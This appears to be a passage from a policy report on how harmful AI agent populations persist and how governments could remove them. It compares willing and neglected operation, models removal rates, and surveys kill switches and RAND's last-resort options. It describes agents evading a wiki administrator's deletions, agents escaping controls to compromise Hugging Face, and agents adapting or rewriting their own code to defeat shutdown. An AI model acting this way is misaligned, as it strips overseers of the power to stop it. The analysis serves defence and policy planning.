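The investigators often couldn't ask the owners, either. They couldn't link 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on how they classified them, to a type of network, let alone a person. The largest group, 56%, was on the networks of telecoms companies that serve homes and small businesses, where a security team may have no way to contact the owner.

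Owners have also been slow to repair these servers, sometimes because nobody told them they needed to. The blogger NewMaxx (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that let strangers read private data from a server's memory, including passwords for other services. The developers released a fix on 25 February, but the release notes didn't identify it as a security update. Ten weeks later, on 5 May, the security company Cyera disclosed the flaw and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet. That estimate isn't comparable with SentinelLABS's count, so it doesn't show that the number had grown.

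ClawBeat reports more than 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations with a flaw that let attackers run their own code. These are closer to the subject because each is an agent program and not just a model. However, the figure is third-hand, and it again counts machines that owners had left open, not ones they had forgotten. Both cases show that many people who run AI software at home or at work don't maintain it. On a badly maintained computer, even an agent its owner wants can end up serving someone else, as infected routers do.

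### Messages on neglected websites

In 2026, researchers found AI agents using nearly abandoned websites to leave messages for one another. The main site was DSE Wiki, a German wiki about 25 years old that had received around 10 edits in the previous two decades. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that automated accounts began editing it on 11 May and made more than 15,000 edits. Some agents appeared to be working on timed web-search tests, and by mid-June they were posting answers for others to use.

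The wiki's administrator eventually noticed and started deleting pages. At the peak, agents created about 400 pages a day while the administrator removed about 100. The administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so agents gave some new ones names beginning with "ZZZ" so they would be deleted last.

The same agents seem to have used other sites too. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports at least 12 more, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Not all of the sites were abandoned. Agents also requested one page of Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, which recorded their queries in a public log.

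The researchers who found the messages believe the agents came from OpenAI's internal experiments. About half of the accounts on DSE Wiki had names that appeared to refer to the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the agents were its own when Lacsina's article appeared in early September. Names are easy to fake, and many companies use Microsoft's cloud, but the test questions make an AI developer's experiment a plausible source.

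If the researchers are right, only the websites were neglected. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled or rented, for research it wanted. Their persistence depended on OpenAI's willing participation, although the company apparently didn't know what they were posting. If someone had told it earlier, it would presumably have stopped the posting, but not necessarily the experiments. Ending the experiments would have stopped the edits on every site at once, even if the sites' owners weren't paying attention.

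On a neglected site, the messages could outlast the agents that wrote them, because a wiki page stays up until somebody deletes it. Agents from a later experiment, or from another company, could find the page and follow its advice. But the DSE Wiki was not completely neglected, since a single administrator who had seen barely any activity in 20 years still cleaned up the site.

### A judgement for each layer

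An AI agent needs a model, a computer to run it and a process that keeps giving it work, and it may also use sites it shares with other agents. Each of these can have a different owner, so the table gives a separate judgment for each.

| Layer | What mostly keeps it running | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models that companies run themselves | Willing participation, for revenue or research | High |
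| Models that people download and run | Willing participation, with an unknown number of forgotten servers | Moderate |
| Rented computing | Willing participation by the cloud company, which receives payment | High |
| Computing on people's own machines | Willing participation, with widespread neglect of security | Moderate |
| Agent processes that hobbyists run | Willing participation that often fades within weeks | Moderate |
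| Agent processes in companies | Probably willing participation for most, with some neglect | Low |
| Sites built for agents | Willing participation by the site's owner | High |
| Old sites that agents have taken over | Neglect, until somebody notices | Moderate |

Confidence is highest where a company pays large bills and can stop the system in one step. GPT-4o fits this well, because OpenAI brought it back when enough customers wanted it and withdrew it when few still used it. Even downloaded models depend on a small number of developers for new versions. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however it counted. But a downloaded copy works without its developer, so whoever has the file decides whether to keep it running.

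The Moltbook studies support the judgement about hobbyists, though not conclusively. Most agents went quiet quickly, as we'd expect if owners stopped agents they no longer wanted, or if owners forgot them and the agents then broke. Either way, forgotten agents didn't build up into a large active population on the site. They could still be running elsewhere, where nobody has counted them.

Neglected agents today would most likely form a decaying remnant. An agent on a forgotten account doesn't normally start replacements for itself, and expired payment cards, retired models and replaced computers gradually remove the old ones. New ones appear only when people set up agents and then lose interest, so their number depends on how fast people adopt agents and how cheap it becomes to leave one running. A worm that used an AI model to break into new machines could instead become a self-renewing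 infection.

The judgement about companies is the one most likely to change. In companies, an agent's cost is the smallest share of the total bill, staff turnover separates agents from the people who started them, and outsiders can't scan for them. A company could measure the problem by deliberately repeating Moltbook's accident. It would let every agent's login details expire on a date announced in advance, then count how many agents nobody renewed access for and how many of those anyone missed.

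## Which kind would make a harmful agent population harder to stop

Suppose a large population of agents was running scams or attacking computer networks, and a government wanted to remove all of them. People might call the population "irreversible" for two reasons. It would be *technically irreversible* if even the most determined defenders couldn't remove copies faster than new ones appeared. It would be *irreversible in practice* if defenders could remove the copies, but nobody able to do so would accept the sacrifices required.

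*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases where it would be effectively impossible for governments to restrain AI development from cases where it would be possible but require great economic, political or social sacrifice. Barnett rates the release of AI models that can run and copy themselves without people as almost impossible to reverse, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgements.

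A population can become technically irreversible just by growing. Suppose every 100 copies start five more each week, and defenders can delete 400 copies a week. They can wipe out a population of 5,000, which gains 250 a week, but not one of 10,000, which gains 500. The tipping point is 400 ÷ 0.05 = 8,000 copies. If the defenders did nothing, the smaller population would reach it in about ten weeks, and they might not realise how little time they had. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return in AI development only after passing it.

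Whether removal is too costly depends partly on who has to pay. Suppose a population of agents does $20 million of damage a year, spread evenly over ten countries, and a clean-up would cost $5 million. Each country loses $2 million a year, so none would recover the cost within a year if it paid alone. Together, they would save $15 million in that year. A disaster or an agreement to share the cost could make the same population worth removing.

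### The case that willing participation is worse

A willing participant can start a new copy as soon as someone deletes the old one. Barnett puts the files of the largest openly available models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Training such a model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. An owner could keep the disk in a drawer during a crackdown and start the agent again a year later. Nobody knows how to prove that all the copies of a model are gone, even if every owner complies.

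Participants can also come to depend on the agents. Officials at the UK Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI. His written reply, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists dependence among six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Removing a system damages the other valuable things that rely on it, so their owners have a reason to oppose the removal. Sourbut asks who the "we" in the question would be, since the people who want to unplug a system may have to overrule the people who need it.

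Even a small number of users can win this argument. Suppose that each year, 60,000 owners gain $1,000 each from agents that cause $100 million of harm, spread over 100 million people. The harm exceeds the benefit by $40 million, but each victim loses only a dollar, so few would write to a politician about it, while many owners would fight to keep their $1,000.

Companies that sell the agents would probably join them. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation, and thinks they may use their own systems to influence public opinion. Barnett also expects some public support from people who use AI as a companion or assistant, though job losses and criminal misuse could turn others against it.

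Sourbut expects emotional dependence on AI systems, and concern for their welfare, to create perhaps as much early resistance as economic dependence does. The campaign to keep GPT-4o fits that prediction, although it failed because its supporters didn't control the computers that ran the model. Even an agent that nobody owns might attract defenders. Hu and Fangting suggest that people could feel the same kind of affection for some ownerless agents as they do for wild mustangs, which they protect as part of their heritage while exterminating feral pigs.

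But people who have reasons to run an agent can also have reasons to stop. In the example above, the government could offer each owner $1,200 a year to give up the agent. That would cost $72 million, less than the harm it would prevent, and leave every owner better off. The government would have to limit the offer to owners already running an agent, because otherwise it might tempt other people to start agents just to be paid to stop. Prosecution can work on people the authorities can find, as most of Ethereum's large builders showed when they dropped Tornado Cash.

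Offering a rival service may cost less than paying or prosecuting owners. If a safer agent did the same job for less money, most owners who cared only about the job would switch. Those attached to a particular agent wouldn't, nor would criminals who wanted an agent because it was harmful. But fewer owners would have to be paid or prosecuted, and removing the old agents would do less damage. Sourbut recommends planning for that damage in advance.

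### The case that neglect is worse

None of these methods works on an owner who has died or doesn't know the agent exists. Hu and Fangting expect defenders to quarantine the agent instead. Websites could stop listing it, companies that issue digital dollars could freeze its money, and data services could refuse its requests. These steps would limit what the agent could do but would not remove it.

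Neglected copies are also available to anyone who finds a way to control them, and Conficker shows how little that can take. In early 2009 its copies tried 250 new web addresses every day in search of instructions, so defenders had to register or block all 250 to keep the attackers from using one. Asghari and colleagues report that the defenders made small mistakes on two occasions in March. The attackers used these mistakes to update some of the copies to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April these copies received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

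An abandoned agent could be more useful to an attacker than an infected camera. It might still have access to a company's email, customer records or bank account, and its messages would come from an address that colleagues trusted. Reviving it could be dangerous even if it had done no harm while neglected.

On the other hand, nobody defends a neglected copy. If one company supplies the model that 30,000 forgotten agents use, it can stop them all by refusing their requests, and few people will complain. Companies are also building ways to stop their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft unit that can halt one request, one agent or every agent on a company's account by blocking the credentials they need. The product can only block credentials that it manages, though, and a forgotten agent may never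 have been connected to it.

A decaying remnant is already losing copies faster than it gains them, so it can't be technically irreversible, though it may still take too long to disappear or cost too much to finish off. A self-renewing infection can be technically irreversible, as can a population whose owners restart copies as fast as defenders delete them.

If defenders wait five years, a neglected population that is decaying will be smaller, but willing participants may have built businesses and habits around their agents, which will make those agents harder to remove. Willing participation therefore seems the harder problem when agents are useful enough for people to depend on them. Neglect is harder when the copies can spread by themselves, or when they could do so much damage that waiting for them to die out is too dangerous.

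### Agents that adapt without an operator

Neglected agents may be harder to stop than the comparison with old botnets suggests. Mozi's code has stopped changing, so defenders who find a weakness in it can keep using that weakness. A capable agent could notice that copies were disappearing and change its methods. In the process Qu and colleagues describe, the agent would watch its earnings, failures and bans, propose a change to its own code, test the change in isolation, deploy it, and reverse it if the results got worse. Emotet needed its criminal operators to rebuild it after a takedown, but an agent with these abilities could do this itself.

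*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, argues that the main difference between AI and ordinary machinery is that an AI system can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it. The system could do this without valuing its own survival. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful steps toward almost any goal, a tendency known as *instrumental convergence*.

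Agents that adapt could be much harder to remove than software that never changes. Suppose defenders begin with a method that removes 10% of a population each week, and nothing replaces the lost copies. If the software never changes, only 0.4% of the original copies remain after a year. If the agents learn to avoid the method, so that its weekly removal rate falls steadily, halving every four weeks, about 52% survive the year. Most of those will survive indefinitely, because by then the method removes almost nothing. If the defenders could introduce an equally good new method every four weeks, only about 1.4% would survive the year, but the defenders would have to keep inventing new methods as the agents adapted.

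*The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on controls outside the agent, such as limits on what it can do and barriers that work without its cooperation. The paper also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to build AI systems whose main goal is their own shutdown. Containment would keep a weak system from shutting itself down, so it would do its assigned work instead. A system strong enough to break out would switch itself off. The paper objects that this helps only if developers then stop building stronger systems. Another problem is that if one copy of a self-rewriting agent lost the shutdown goal through a faulty update, it would keep running after the others had switched themselves off, and any copies it made would inherit the fault.

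Unattended agents may also not last long enough to adapt. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, points out that they need computing power, storage and money. Mozi can run on a cheap camera, but a large model needs specialised chips that few household devices contain. Rohlf attributes the decline of the internet's big worms to several changes, including faster security updates, better detection and less uniform software. Attackers also began saving valuable security flaws for spying and theft, which a conspicuous worm would have exposed.

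Rohlf doubted that AI models could break into secure systems, but Axios reports that in 2026, AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument about cost is still persuasive, because breaking into a computer doesn't help an agent much if the computer is too weak to run its model. Agents that rented computing instead would have to cover their costs, which none of the businesses in the recent trials managed.

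Unattended agents also break. Qu and colleagues warn that small mistakes accumulate over long tasks and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage abilities it already had. If each agent had a 1% chance per day of meeting a problem it couldn't fix, such as a changed login page or a bad update to its own code, only about 3% would still be running after a year. If the daily chance were 0.1%, about 69% would be. An agent skilled enough to get around defenders would probably also be good at fixing everyday faults, so progress in AI could make agents harder to shut down and less likely to break at about the same time.

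Until then, a neglected agent is more likely to stop working than to outwit anyone, though how long that will remain true is uncertain. An agent would also have to keep its computing resources and credentials long enough to use its skill, and a company that controls either could stop it without predicting how it would adapt.

### A worked example with 100,000 agents

Suppose a harmful population contains 100,000 agents. Willing owners run 60,000, neglectful owners have forgotten 30,000, and the other 10,000 are self-funded agents with no attentive principal. Governments remove the willing owners' reward, and 90% of those owners stop their agents. The neglected agents decline at Conficker's median rate of 37% a year. The number of self-funded agents stays the same because they replace their losses.

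After a year, 6,000 willingly run agents, about 18,800 neglected ones and 10,000 self-funded ones remain. The population has fallen by almost two-thirds, and the neglected share has risen from 30% to 54%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Willing | Neglected | Self-funded | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 | 18,800 | 10,000 | 34,800 |
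| Only half of the willing owners stop | 30,000 | 18,800 | 10,000 | 58,800 |
| Neglected agents decline by 23% a year | 6,000 | 23,100 | 10,000 | 39,100 |
| Neglected agents decline by 50% a year | 6,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 31,000 |
| Companies delete 90% of neglected agents at the start | 6,000 | 1,900 | 10,000 | 17,900 |
| Self-funded agents grow by 2% a week | 6,000 | 18,800 | 28,000 | 52,800 |
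| Self-funded agents all go bankrupt | 6,000 | 18,800 | 0 | 24,800 |
| Governments inform owners but leave the reward | 60,000 | 7,100 | 10,000 | 77,100 |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that neglectful owners respond as well as the companies that discovered their comatose servers. Even so, informing owners leaves more than twice as many agents as removing the reward, because most of this population is willing. With 60,000 neglected agents and 30,000 willing ones, informing owners would have left about 54,000 agents and removing the reward about 51,000.

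Neglected agents are the largest remaining group if more than about 69% of the willing owners stop. Varying the rate of decline within Conficker's range doesn't change this ranking, but a quick bulk deletion or growth among the self-funded agents does. At 2% growth a week, the self-funded agents nearly triple in a year and eventually outnumber any group that isn't growing.

The ranking also depends on when somebody counts. If the other two groups stayed constant, the neglected agents would fall below the 10,000 self-funded ones after about two years and four months, and below the 6,000 willing ones after about three years and five months. An official who counted after one year would find mostly neglected agents, while a successor who counted four years later would find mostly self-funded and willing ones.

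The 37% rate is probably too slow for agents that use a company's model over the internet, because the company will retire the model and payment cards will expire. If half of the neglected agents stopped every three months, fewer than 1,900 would remain after a year. Conficker's rate may better suit agents that run on their owners' computers, since those agents can keep working until the hardware fails.

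Total harm also depends on how much harm each agent does. The remaining willing owners can repair their agents, give them newer models and choose more profitable victims. If each of their 6,000 agents did more than about three times as much harm as a neglected one, together they would do more harm than the 18,800 neglected agents.

### Last-resort technical options

If agents threatened people on a large scale and ordinary measures had failed, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure they all depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, assesses three such options. Each might have worldwide reach, and the United States could conceivably carry it out alone and at short notice. The report leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and ways to deter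 or persuade an AI, so its pessimistic findings apply only to extreme responses to a catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken it tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Strong pulses would also cover only a small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war, and the damage to power and communications might hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

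The pulse would hit computers whether or not their owners wanted the agents. It would do more lasting damage to a neglected population, because willing owners could restart agents from backups on new machines, while neglectful owners wouldn't restart an agent they had never known about. However, a forgotten agent in a well-shielded data centre could survive.

Governments might instead try to shut down the internet, to stop the agents from spreading and working together. They could attack the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are based in the United States. If those servers went down, most name lookups would probably fail within about a day, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses or find them another way.

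Another method would disrupt the system that routes traffic between large networks. To do this, the United States would need to control nearly all the biggest network companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes.

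Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. It would mainly reduce the rate at which new copies replace lost ones. Agents that call a company's model over the internet would stop working at once, and self-funded agents would lose their customers and means of payment. But a neglected agent on a timer could start again when the connection returned, and so could an agent with a willing owner. Governments would also have trouble warning owners or sending deletion commands, since they normally do both over the internet.

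The third option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on many hijacked machines. Vermeer thinks this kind of tool is more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. Strict limits on the hunter's behaviour might cause it to lose to an opponent without them, but removing those limits might let it escape human control.

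Deleting copies directly works best when they are running because of neglect. An owner who wants the agent to keep running could block the deleting program, disconnect the computer or restore the agent from a backup. Digital vermin would make computing scarcer for everyone, including the owners of harmless programs. If their makers lost control of them, the vermin would become another infection that keeps renewing itself.

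None of these options would give a willing owner a reason to stop running an agent. Vermeer concludes that the options probably wouldn't be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and agreeing in advance how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

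Governments could prepare one measure in advance that would work on both willing and neglectful owners. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. An agent on a forgotten machine would stop when the licence expired because nobody would renew it, and a willing owner would need permission to keep an agent running. Existing versions of the technology aren't secure enough to resist a sophisticated attack, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. Chips sold without the licensing mechanism would keep working until they wore out.
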